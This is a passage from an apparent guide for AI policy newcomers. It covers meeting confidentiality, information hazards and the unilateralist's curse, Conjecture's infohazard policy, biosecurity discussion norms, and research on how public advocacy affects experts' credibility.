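Members gave longer, more scripted speeches and talked with each other less. Newer members withdrew the most from the debate, covered a narrower range of topics, and became less likely than veterans to oppose Greenspan's proposals.

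Publicity also seems to have made members prepare better. When they described the state of the economy, earlier in each meeting, they used 53% more numbers on average. The increase was larger among newer members, who also raised a wider range of topics. Colleagues, especially Greenspan, became more likely to take up the topics newer members raised. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

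The average changes are less reliable than the comparisons between members. The economy changed over those eight years, and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions. Comparing members within the same meetings largely avoids these problems. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in 1990, they found almost no differences of this kind. The evidence on dissent is weaker, because the gap between newer and more experienced members was not statistically significant when they used Meade and Stasavage's own measure.

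Members may now do some of their arguing outside the meeting. Between 1994 and 2013, regional presidents cast 72 of the committee's 76 dissenting votes, although governors had often dissented in earlier decades. Calomiris (2020) thinks members now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting, and Greenspan did visit governors individually in the week before each meeting. Private discussion probably doesn't explain all of Hansen and colleagues' results, which were stronger for the presidents alone, who worked far from Greenspan's office.

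Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, modelled the committee's decisions from 1970 to 2008 to test whether publicity improved members' advice. They estimate that it made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, even though it reduced dissent. The estimated effect was positive in recessions and negative in booms. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about what the right policy was.

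None of these studies tests the Rule itself. The committee went from near-total secrecy to publishing every remark with a name attached, while the Rule lets people repeat remarks immediately but keeps the names private. Central bankers who must agree on a decision also differ from workshop guests. Still, the results support the claim that people disagree and ask questions more freely when nobody will quote them, and newcomers probably gain the most. The results also suggest that anonymous speakers may prepare less, a drawback that hosts rarely mention.

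### AI policy meetings and the case against the Rule

Several recent AI policy meetings have used the Rule and have reported what people said in different ways. In December 2025, experts met to discuss "red lines" that AI should never cross and how to prepare for serious incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention and Preparedness* (2026) explains that the nonprofit transcribed the closed sessions, removed identifying details and analysed the text. A transcript preserves much more than a few people's notes would, but participants have to trust the host with the unedited version.

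Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), a report on another series of AI workshops, quotes only people who explicitly agreed to be quoted. Before a July 2026 dialogue on international cooperation, the organisers sent participants a briefing, which Brookings later published as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Outsiders can therefore read the background to the discussion without learning who argued for what.

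Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer who often attends events under the Rule, objects to using it by default. If a company lobbyist says the real problem is that people don't trust companies enough, readers should treat the remark differently than if a consumer advocate had said it. They can't do that if a report attributes the remark only to "a participant". In AI policy, this could make a company's lobbying position look like the view of independent experts.

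Albert also points out that the Rule suits people whose employers restrict what they can say, and disadvantages those who gave up such jobs so they could speak openly. A junior researcher may contribute the best idea in a workshop and see it appear uncredited in the final report. Others in the room may remember who said it, but Albert expects them to remember contributions more readily from people who already get more recognition, and women and people of colour to lose out.

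This is a strong objection to using the Rule by default, but a weaker objection to ever using it. A mid-level official who doubts their own department's plan could not say so on the record, so the other participants would learn less. But the Rule also covers a senior executive who could easily defend the company's position in public.

Albert suggests that organisers ask participants whether they want anonymity, credit or payment. Hosts could also reveal a speaker's type of employer when enough people in the room share it. At Lee's workshop, "a company employee" would fit six people, and readers would learn from it that the warning about customers moving abroad came from industry. The host would need to announce this exception in advance, because speakers can expect their affiliation to stay private under the ordinary Rule.

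## Information that may be harmful to spread

A newcomer can do harm by repeating something that no contract or meeting rule forbids them to share. News of a weakness in a regulation or an AI model, for example, helps both the people who want to fix it and those who want to exploit it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes false rumours, though they can also do damage. Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can hurt people, but did not assess how common such harm is or whether it outweighs the benefits of openness.

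### Data, ideas and attention

Suppose a junior analyst at a think tank finds a gap in chip export rules that smugglers could exploit. What the analyst does next could create three of Bostrom's types of information hazard.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. For the analyst, it might be a spreadsheet of the shipments that inspectors would miss. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that someone with the right skills can use without such details. An experienced smuggler might need only one sentence describing the gap. Even proof that something is possible can help, since other people then know that working it out is worth the effort.

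An attention hazard comes from pointing to information that is already public. For example, page 90 of a consultation document may reveal a gap that smugglers could use. Smugglers have many routes to choose from, so a report that ranks this gap as the most serious helps them find the best one. Newcomers easily miss this hazard because "it's already public" is a good defence in other situations, such as under most NDAs.

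The best-known example is a 1999 email in which the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple the weapons were to produce. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, by Bakerlee and Alexanian, cites the email as a warning to people who discuss such threats for a living.

Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Nonlinear, an incubator for new charities, points out in a digest of the debate about information hazards that it is hard to tell how often this happens, because people only hear about the attempts at suppression that failed. The digest also includes a simple test for deciding how much to worry. People should first ask how large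 an effect the information could have. If the effect is small, they can share it normally. If it is large, they should ask how soon others would discover it anyway.

The gap the analyst found could have a large effect, and smugglers may not have noticed it yet. The obvious step is to tell only Lee, the imaginary export official, for now. Computer security has a similar norm of keeping quiet about a flaw until there is a fix. But a software company can often fix a flaw in weeks, while a new export rule may take a year. If Lee does nothing for that long, the case for publishing gets stronger, because smugglers have had more time to find the gap themselves and public pressure may be the only way to close it.

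### Should officials hear about AI's military value?

People who want governments to take AI seriously can easily argue that AI will matter in war, but this argument may do harm. An official who hears that AI could decide the next war may fund a faster military programme, and rival countries may then do the same.

Bostrom explains how inventing a new weapon early can leave even the leading country worse off. Military secrets leak, and they may leak faster when the leader is further ahead of its rivals. A country that is already far ahead may therefore gain little lasting advantage from the invention, and both sides get the more destructive weapon sooner.

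In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, credit that disclosure with triggering Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, after concluding that the German threat was smaller than it had seemed.

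Withholding information can also do harm. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that officials who do not understand what AI means for national security may over-regulate to guard against the worst case, for example by blocking publications or restricting researchers' travel. The effect of sharing also depends on the information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that giving a rival state information about AI safety would signal a wish to cooperate and avoid a race. It compares this to giving the Soviet Union technology that hinders the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

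The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so a newcomer who tells an American official that AI has military uses is telling them almost nothing new. But a newcomer should ask a mentor before making a new and specific claim about what a particular model could do for an army.

### The unilateralist's curse

The analyst who found the gap in the export rules is probably not the only one to have noticed it. Suppose ten analysts at different think tanks have found it, and publishing it now would do more harm than good. Each wants to do the right thing and decides alone whether to publish. Even if nine keep quiet, smugglers learn about the gap if the tenth publishes it.

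When any one of several people can act for everybody, the person with the most optimistic view of the action decides whether it happens. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Ordinary errors of judgement are enough to cause it, even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased, because the group acts on the highest estimate instead of the average one.

The size of the problem follows from simple probability. Let *p* be the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful disclosure to be good, and let *N* be the number of people who could make it. Each person holds back with probability 1−*p*. If they judge independently, all of them hold back with probability (1−*p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them discloses is

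1 − (1−*p*)^*N*

If ten analysts each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 65%. The table shows how quickly this chance grows with the number of analysts.

| Chance that each person misjudges | 1 person | 10 people | 25 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
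| 1% | 1% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 72% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 93% | 99.5% |

A few hundred people in AI policy read the same documents, so the right-hand columns are realistic for anything easy to notice. The top row also shows that good judgement helps a great deal, since fifty careful people are less likely to leak something than ten careless ones.

### When people make the same mistake

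The formula assumes that each person's errors are independent, which is rarely true in a small field. The ten analysts may have attended the same fellowship and read the same newsletter. If they all relied on one source and thought exactly alike, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a disclosure would fall from 65% to 10%. If they were equally likely to think exactly alike or independently, the chance would be the average of the two, or about 38%.

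For a given error rate, shared opinions weaken the curse, but they also make agreement less reassuring. Suppose each of ten analysts would wrongly back publication one time in ten. If they judge independently, a majority will be wrong only about once in 7,000 votes. If they all think alike, the vote will be wrong one time in ten, the same as asking one of them. A newcomer who checks a plan with five friends from the same programme may be getting something closer to one opinion than five.

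### What a group can do about it

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel out the curse. They suggest several ways to do this for different situations.

The most natural response is for the analysts to talk to each other, since sharing their evidence and reasoning may lead them to agree. But they may not know who else has found the gap, and discussing it widely would spread the information they are worried about. People also go on disagreeing after long discussions.

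Someone who cannot consult anybody can still raise their own standard for acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculated by how much in a simple model where an action is as likely to be good as bad, and each person's estimate of its value contains a random error about as large as the typical value. A person deciding alone should act whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real people cannot do this calculation, since values seldom come as precise numbers. But anyone can ask a rougher question: "If several others know this and have all kept quiet, what might they have seen that I haven't?"

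The remaining approach is to defer to a group decision even while disagreeing with it. The group might follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote. A person who cannot organise a vote can imagine one, and act only if they think most of the others would approve. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines.

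Requiring everybody's consent creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides for everyone. Suppose that publishing a warning would do good, and that each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If any of them can veto it, the chance that somebody does is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" an initiative, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as real examples.

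One reason to still lean towards caution, which Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues give in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, is that nobody can take back a disclosure, while a person who has kept quiet can always speak later. This is a good argument for waiting a week to consult people, but it is weaker when waiting also closes off options, such as when the public comment period on a rule is about to end. The advice from 80,000 Hours to heed a significant minority is a sensible middle course, because it gives no single person a veto.

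### Is acting alone usually bad?

Many people have done good by ignoring their colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. One reply is to include more people in the vote, such as the public, who might well have wanted to know. Another is that people remember successful rebels more easily than unsuccessful ones.

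In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also worried that a norm of deferring to the group helps powerful groups stick together. A criminal cartel works better if none of its bosses ever acts alone, and the same could be true of a company whose staff all know about a dangerous product.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the risk of losing funding or promotion, and that a general rule against acting alone would add to it. The essay recommends that people who want to stop a disclosure explain what specific harm it would do. This is good advice for mentors, since "other people might disagree" is an argument against almost anything. But sometimes nobody should describe the specific harm in public.

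*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a way to decide when the curse matters. Society has many checks on individual error. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new drug does little harm, because years of trials will catch the mistake. The curse is most dangerous where such checks are missing. Armstrong thought this was likely for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and described future AI as all three. Ten years later there are more AI laws, but they mostly regulate companies, so a newcomer's blog post is still checked only if the newcomer arranges it.

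### Conjecture's three labels

Few AI organisations have published their rules on harmful information. The AI safety company Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022, partly so that outsiders could hold the company to it. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of more capable AI, such as a faster way to train models, and explicitly excludes anything that would merely be bad publicity. The distinction is useful because an organisation that calls its embarrassing facts "hazards" can hide them while appearing responsible.

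Staff give every project one of three labels.

| Label | Who may know | Who must agree before more people can know |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | To make it private, everyone on the project and the coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as another research organisation | To make it public, everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody, though staff should still use discretion |

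The coordinator is the chief executive, who knows about all secret and private projects and settles doubtful cases. Anyone may ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. The company dismisses people who leak on purpose, including senior managers, but treats honest mistakes leniently so that staff will report them.

Conjecture uses arithmetic to explain why lists should be short. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. This is the same calculation as the unilateralist's curse, and it has the same weakness, because it assumes that people act independently when colleagues' habits affect one another.

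The worked scenarios may be the most useful part for a newcomer. In one, an employee at a coffee meeting hears someone describe an idea close to a secret project. The employee can listen and learn how far along the other person is, but must not discuss the project, even if they will never meet again. In another, an employee accidentally reveals something and realises it immediately. They should tell the project leader and the coordinator before going back to the people who heard it, since a badly worded request for secrecy could make matters worse.

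Conjecture wants its staff to be open about having a secrecy policy when somebody asks directly, but it also advises them to avoid hinting that hazardous information exists, and usually to talk about other work instead. This advice conflicts when somebody asks. The rule for loosening a secret also comes close to requiring everyone's consent. If four people on a project and the coordinator each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, a harmless secret would stay secret 41% of the time.

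The company accepts this bias because it thinks a leak could be catastrophic. It also recognises that secrecy strains staff, who may be unable to tell their friends what they do, and suggests giving everyone at least one project that isn't secret. A think tank could adopt the labels and the coordinator without the rest. The analyst with the export gap would benefit just from knowing whom to ask.

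### Guidance for discussion groups

Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian wrote their guidance for people who are new to biosecurity, the effort to prevent dangerous outbreaks. BlueDot Impact adapted it for groups taking its course on pandemics, in a version last updated in May 2024. The guidance suits beginners better than Conjecture's policy, because a reading group has no contracts, access lists or coordinator.

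Bakerlee and Alexanian ask groups not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm and to use well-known historical examples instead. They recommend focusing on measures that would help against many threats, such as better detection of outbreaks, since people can discuss these without describing any particular threat. They also tell participants to consult others, ideally more experienced people, before doing anything significant alone, such as publishing a blog post, because even if 24 people have kept an idea to themselves, the 25th can spread it irreversibly.

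Much of the guidance is about how to handle conversations politely. When a discussion turns risky, a participant can interrupt and say so, suggest a historical example, or quietly change the subject if an objection would only draw attention. Sometimes it is best to speak to the person afterwards. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect everyone, including themselves, to make mistakes, and want people to respond kindly.

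The same approach works in an AI policy group. Suppose the group is discussing who should be responsible for preventing attacks on a power grid, and someone starts listing ways a model could help with one. The facilitator might say, "We don't need the method to decide who should be responsible. Can we use an attack that has already been in the news?"

The guidance illustrates why early disclosure matters with a calculation that contains a mistake. Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a threat that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody discloses it, it will still become widely known in ten years, which leaves 20 years of exposure. Disclosing it today would increase the exposure by half, to 30 years. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

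The threat makes up 5% of the total risk, so increasing it by half raises the total risk by 2.5% of its original value, not by 2.5 percentage points. If the total risk over 30 years is 10%, it rises by 0.25 points, to 10.25%. The published figure is ten times too high in this case, and would be right only if a catastrophe were otherwise certain. A rise of 0.25 points in the chance of a global catastrophe would still be terrible, so the argument still holds. But the benefits of disclosure, which the calculation leaves out, could more easily outweigh the smaller increase.

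### Deference without reasons

The strongest complaints about this kind of caution come from people who work in biosecurity within effective altruism. They say that senior people disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and often cannot explain a decision without revealing the hazard. Junior people therefore learn to defer without hearing the reasons, and cannot tell good judgements from bad ones. Some of them stick to a short list of approved projects because those seem safe to talk about. The few people whose opinions count, including staff at the main funder, have little time to explain their reasoning.

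The problem gets worse when advocates deal with officials. An advocate might, for example, ask a government to stockpile 80 million high-grade respirators at $500 each. Officials would want to know what threat could justify spending $40 billion, and an advocate who replied "I can't tell you" would sound either ignorant or dishonest. Critics say such answers have already made people outside the movement suspicious of it.

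An AI policy adviser could end up in the same position. If the adviser tells Lee to lower a computing threshold but will not say why, Lee cannot defend the change to the department's lawyers, and the department cannot explain it when it publishes the final rule. The adviser may be able to describe the danger without revealing the method, by saying what a model could do and how confident the testers are. If that isn't enough, a small meeting with officials with the right clearances is better than an unexplained request.

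These complaints rest on individual experience, and nobody has measured how common the problem is. They may also apply less to AI, since the same critics contrast the silence in biosecurity with the lively public debate about AI safety. But Nonlinear's digest mentions a survey of people in effective altruism in which a few respondents also thought certain groups were far more cautious than experts considered necessary.

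Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that restricting discussion is "awful" for people's understanding of the subject, but say that their rules are for beginners in reading groups, and that someone in a position to develop a defence may have good reason to learn the details. In their experience, people can usually use historical cases to decide what to work on, without inventing new threats. They answer the objection that somebody less responsible will reveal the idea anyway by saying that this could take a long time, as it did with natural selection, which Charles Darwin thought of about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace did.

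Others in the field reply that hazards explain only part of the secrecy. Organisations also stay quiet because writing things up takes time, or because they worry about donors and publicity. They could therefore safely publish much more, such as comparisons of different strategies for the same goal.

The critics propose three remedies. A manual would list what is safe to discuss, so newcomers do not have to guess. Bakerlee and Alexanian have started one by listing topics that experienced colleagues consider generally safe. A hotline would let a newcomer ask a trusted person, "Is this a hazard, and where could I discuss it?" A closed online forum would let vetted members debate harder cases and learn from the answers.

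The manual is the cheapest and would reach the most people, but it can only cover topics someone has already thought of. The hotline could handle new cases, but it would give a few people a lot of influence, and newcomers might still get answers without reasons. The forum would do the most to explain decisions, but it would collect the most sensitive discussions in one place, where one careless or dishonest member could leak them all.

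*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a more formal way to make researchers justify secrecy. They would choose between full publication, publication with sensitive parts removed, access for vetted outsiders and delayed release. To withhold anything, they would need approval from a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and, in most cases, an outside expert. The committee would record who could misuse the information, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether there was a safer way to share it, how much to release now and when to reconsider.

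A public log would then record the type of material withheld, the review date and the committee members' names. Anyone could appeal, and at least half of the members hearing the appeal would be new to the case. A junior researcher could see that particular people had considered the secret and would have to consider it again, without learning what it was. The procedure is probably too slow for a newcomer with a draft blog post. Navaie tested part of the wider proposal, a scoring system for research papers, on eight papers, but that did not test the committee.

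### Has caution eased?

People in AI policy now talk much more openly about catastrophe in general. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI. One in three of the lawmakers the group met supported a statement saying that AI could cause human extinction, although people had told the group that lawmakers never would. ControlAI (2026) reports that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. These are the campaign's own figures and leave out everyone who declined a meeting, but they show that the subject is no longer taboo.

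The debate about whether AI could cause human extinction had reached the general public by September 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague there, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people were shocked to learn that AI researchers routinely discuss such numbers.

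Much of the earlier reluctance came from fear of looking foolish. Caution about technical detail is meant to prevent harm, and there is little sign that it has eased. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends sharing findings as far as possible, but says that a team that believes it has built a conscious system generally should not publish the full technical details, because others might copy the system and mistreat it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that information hazards, national security laws and weapons treaties make it hard to study whether AI helps people develop biological or chemical weapons. Researchers often test models on similar but harmless tasks instead, and officials remain very uncertain about the risk.

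The trend is hard to confirm because no survey tracks how cautious AI policy organisations are, and the most secretive ones publish the least about their rules. The new openness could also do harm. Wasil and colleagues list hype among the ways information about AI can be harmful, since it encourages companies to race. Some people read Hubinger's post as marketing for Anthropic, which was weeks from selling shares to the public. Investors and generals can also take a warning that AI could overpower humanity as a sign that it will be powerful.

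That objection was stronger when few people had heard the warning. If a newcomer tells an official in late 2026 that many AI researchers fear extinction, the official has probably already read it in the news. But if the official asks exactly how a particular model could help cause a catastrophe, the newcomer should offer to find out who can answer safely.

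## Public statements and credibility with officials

Officials can come across what newcomers to AI policy write in public before meeting them. Staying silent also holds newcomers back, because people in the field get noticed through their written work, which Brundage calls "in some sense the currency" of AI policy careers. Newcomers therefore have to learn to distinguish statements that damage their credibility from those that only feel risky.

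### How officials come across a statement

The simplest way for a public statement to reach an official is through a search. Before a meeting, an aide may spend five minutes on the first page of results and write two lines about the visitor for the official. A sarcastic post that thousands of people shared may appear above a report that took six months to write.

Opponents search more thoroughly. A lobbyist fighting a bill can collect the most extreme things its supporters have written and give them to committee staff, who may read them before hearing the case for the bill.

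Journalists can also bring a statement to an official's attention. Suppose a reporter finds that a fellow in a senator's office once wrote that the government should shut down every AI company, and asks the senator's press secretary whether the senator agrees. Whatever the answer, the fellow has created a problem for the office and may get fewer sensitive assignments.

Since 2016, US rules have let investigators read the public social media posts of people who need a security clearance. They look for things like foreign influence and carelessness with protected information, so bragging about a leak is much worse than holding an unpopular opinion. For political appointments, though, opinions can matter a lot. In 2017 President Trump reportedly turned down Elliott Abrams, an experienced diplomat, for the second-highest job in the State Department after learning that Abrams had criticised him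 during the campaign. Abrams became a special envoy two years later.

### What mentors warn against

Mentors warn newcomers about overconfident forecasts because people remember them after the date has passed. An analyst who writes "AI will replace most office workers by June" gives opponents something to quote when June ends and it hasn't happened. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, argues that confidence counts for little in a parliament, where everybody is trying to influence somebody. Lawmakers respond better to advisers who know the details and are open about how certain they are.

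Claims outside one's expertise are risky for a similar reason. An official who catches an analyst making a mistake about the official's own subject will start to doubt everything else the analyst says. Siddiqui, in *This Is DC’s Unsung Skill, From the Capitol to K Street*, considers "knowing what you don't know" the most important lesson of a Washington career and warns that nobody can count on a second chance. García Martínez tells lawmakers when a question falls outside her field.

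Insults make enemies of people whose help the newcomer may need. The target might later chair a committee or sit on a hiring panel, and Siddiqui observes that nobody in Washington achieves anything significant alone. Social media encourages insults and, in Brundage's experience, makes the field look more divided than it is.

Partisan online posts can close off jobs. 80,000 Hours advises newcomers that they may lose flexibility if people associate them too closely with one party, whether through a job or through donations to candidates. A partisan record may help congressional staff, who almost always pick a party and stay with it, but it is more of a problem for someone who wants to advise both parties from a think tank. Larger donations to federal candidates appear in a public database, so an aide can find them as well as the posts.

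Newcomers may also seem to speak for an employer when they don't mean to. Brundage notes that readers may take a paper by someone in industry or government as the organisation's official position. A disclaimer such as "views my own" helps only a little. White House staff have even less freedom because, according to 80,000 Hours, they have to advance the administration's policies regardless of their personal views.

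### Does speaking out cost experts credibility?

This advice comes from experience. Researchers have tested a related question, which is whether the public trusts scientists less when they take sides.

In 2014, Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts. In some versions of the post, Wilson discussed policy options or urged people to act, and in others he recommended a specific policy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson lost credibility only when he called for new nuclear power plants. In their 2017 paper, the researchers concluded that climate scientists have considerable room to advocate without harming their own credibility or their field's.

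A single post by a fictional scientist is a weak test of how a career of public statements affects credibility. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the results but warned colleagues not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

Endorsing a politician had a much larger effect. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president the year before, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Without that news, Trump and Biden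 supporters differed by only 0.39 standard deviations in their trust in its knowledge.

The endorsement also changed behaviour. When Zhang offered participants articles about vaccines and new variants of COVID-19, 37% of the Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article. Reading about the endorsement instead cut this share by 14 percentage points. It also slightly reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general. Biden supporters trusted the journal only slightly more, and Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

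Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure *Nature* had made one. If the same is true of individuals as of journals, an analyst known for neutrality stands to lose more trust from a partisan post than a known party loyalist does. The experiment measured reactions only immediately after participants read the news, so it cannot show how long the distrust lasted.

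Donner's proposed scale of advocacy helps explain why the two experiments differ. It runs from explaining the science, through supporting a policy, to urging particular political tactics, with the risk to credibility rising at each step. Telling people how to vote is near the high-risk end.

Newer studies mostly fit this pattern. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate profiles of invented scientists whose posts leaned left, right or neither way. The table compares each group with scientists who posted nothing political.

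| Scientist's posts | Credibility | Readers' willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −11% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave similar results. Within these averages, ratings differed by the respondent's party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally, while Republicans generally preferred moderate Republican scientists. A sample of 135 journalists rated Republican scientists 33% lower for credibility than neutral ones, and Democratic scientists only 5% lower, probably because many of the journalists were liberal.

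Alabrese and colleagues also found that Republicans trusted economists less just for sharing research that conflicted with Republican views on a politically charged subject. An AI policy analyst could have the same problem. If the parties divide over state AI laws, even a neutral summary of a study of those laws may look like taking sides.

In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary activism with breaking the law. In their first experiment, 491 Americans read about one scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and another who gave public lectures and talked to the media. They rated the activist slightly less competent than the other scientist (5.44 against 5.65 out of 7), but agreed with both about equally.

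In the second experiment, 636 people compared a scientist arrested for blocking a railway with one who only taught and did research. They rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, and the other scientist's at 8.15. They also trusted the arrested scientist's field a little less. Everyone saw both scientists, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than it would be in ordinary life.

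Another large experiment gives a less worrying result. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, asked 2,856 Americans about scientists and protests against oil and gas drilling. As Thürmer and colleagues summarise it, scientists who joined a protest were no less credible than those who only endorsed it. But the experiment did not compare either group with scientists who stayed out of the matter, and neither kind of support made people more likely to oppose drilling.

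*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a 2025 survey of 71,922 people, found that most respondents in most countries agreed that scientists should engage more in policymaking. Thürmer and colleagues cite a US survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates.

These experiments measure the public's trust rather than officials', and none of them covers AI. An official may meet the same analyst repeatedly and can check the analyst's work with colleagues, so a single post should matter less. But officials also have to worry about how a meeting would look to their boss or to voters, so they may avoid an adviser they trust. Newcomers also resemble the fictional scientists in the experiments, because officials have little besides their public statements to judge them by. The results give newcomers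 a good reason to avoid party endorsements, but only a weak reason to avoid recommending policies.

### Helen Toner's paper

Careful research can cause trouble too, especially when its author has two roles. In October 2023 Helen Toner, an established researcher rather than a newcomer, was both a member of OpenAI's board and a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That month she published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The report examines how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It focuses on "costly signals", meaning promises or actions whose makers will suffer if they fail to follow through.

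One case study compared OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. According to the study, the launch of ChatGPT seemed to have driven other companies to cut corners, and Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot was a costly signal of restraint.

The New York Times later reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained to Toner about the paper. In an email to colleagues, Altman wrote that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. Senior figures at OpenAI discussed whether she should leave the board.

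Instead, on 17 November, Toner and three other board members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit. Altman was back within five days, and Toner left the board.

The paper alone may not explain Altman's dismissal. In May 2024 Toner said that after the paper appeared, Altman lied to other board members to try to push her out, but that the board was already seriously discussing firing him. According to OpenAI, an outside law firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety.

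Many newcomers have both a fellowship and a host organisation, or consult alongside a research job. They should ask each organisation about its rules before writing about it, and warn the people concerned about any criticism before publication so that nobody first learns of it from a reporter. But if everyone with inside knowledge of a company avoided writing about it, readers would lose some of the best-informed comparisons between companies.

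### The case for candour

Some people in the field think newcomers already hear too much advice to be careful. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2025, MIRI president Nate Soares argues that people who fear a catastrophe should tell officials so plainly. MIRI campaigns to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities.

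Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests were worried about AI wiping out humanity but, trying to sound reasonable, said only that it might help Iran obtain nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger, and that AI could start to escape human control within three years.

According to Soares, hiding the main concern also makes people suspicious. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to take safety precautions and report on them. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause human extinction. He argues that without that explanation, politicians saw an attempt to burden an ordinary industry, because people who feared extinction would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. Advocates who stay quiet about extinction this year may also struggle to explain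 next year why they never mentioned it.

Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of a statement, not its tone. A polite analyst can tell a senator, "You don't have to agree with me, but this is what I think the evidence shows", and then work with the senator on something they both support. Analysts don't have to share Soares's pessimism either. One who thinks the risk is moderate should say so, and one who thinks it is large should not call it a remote possibility to avoid an awkward silence.

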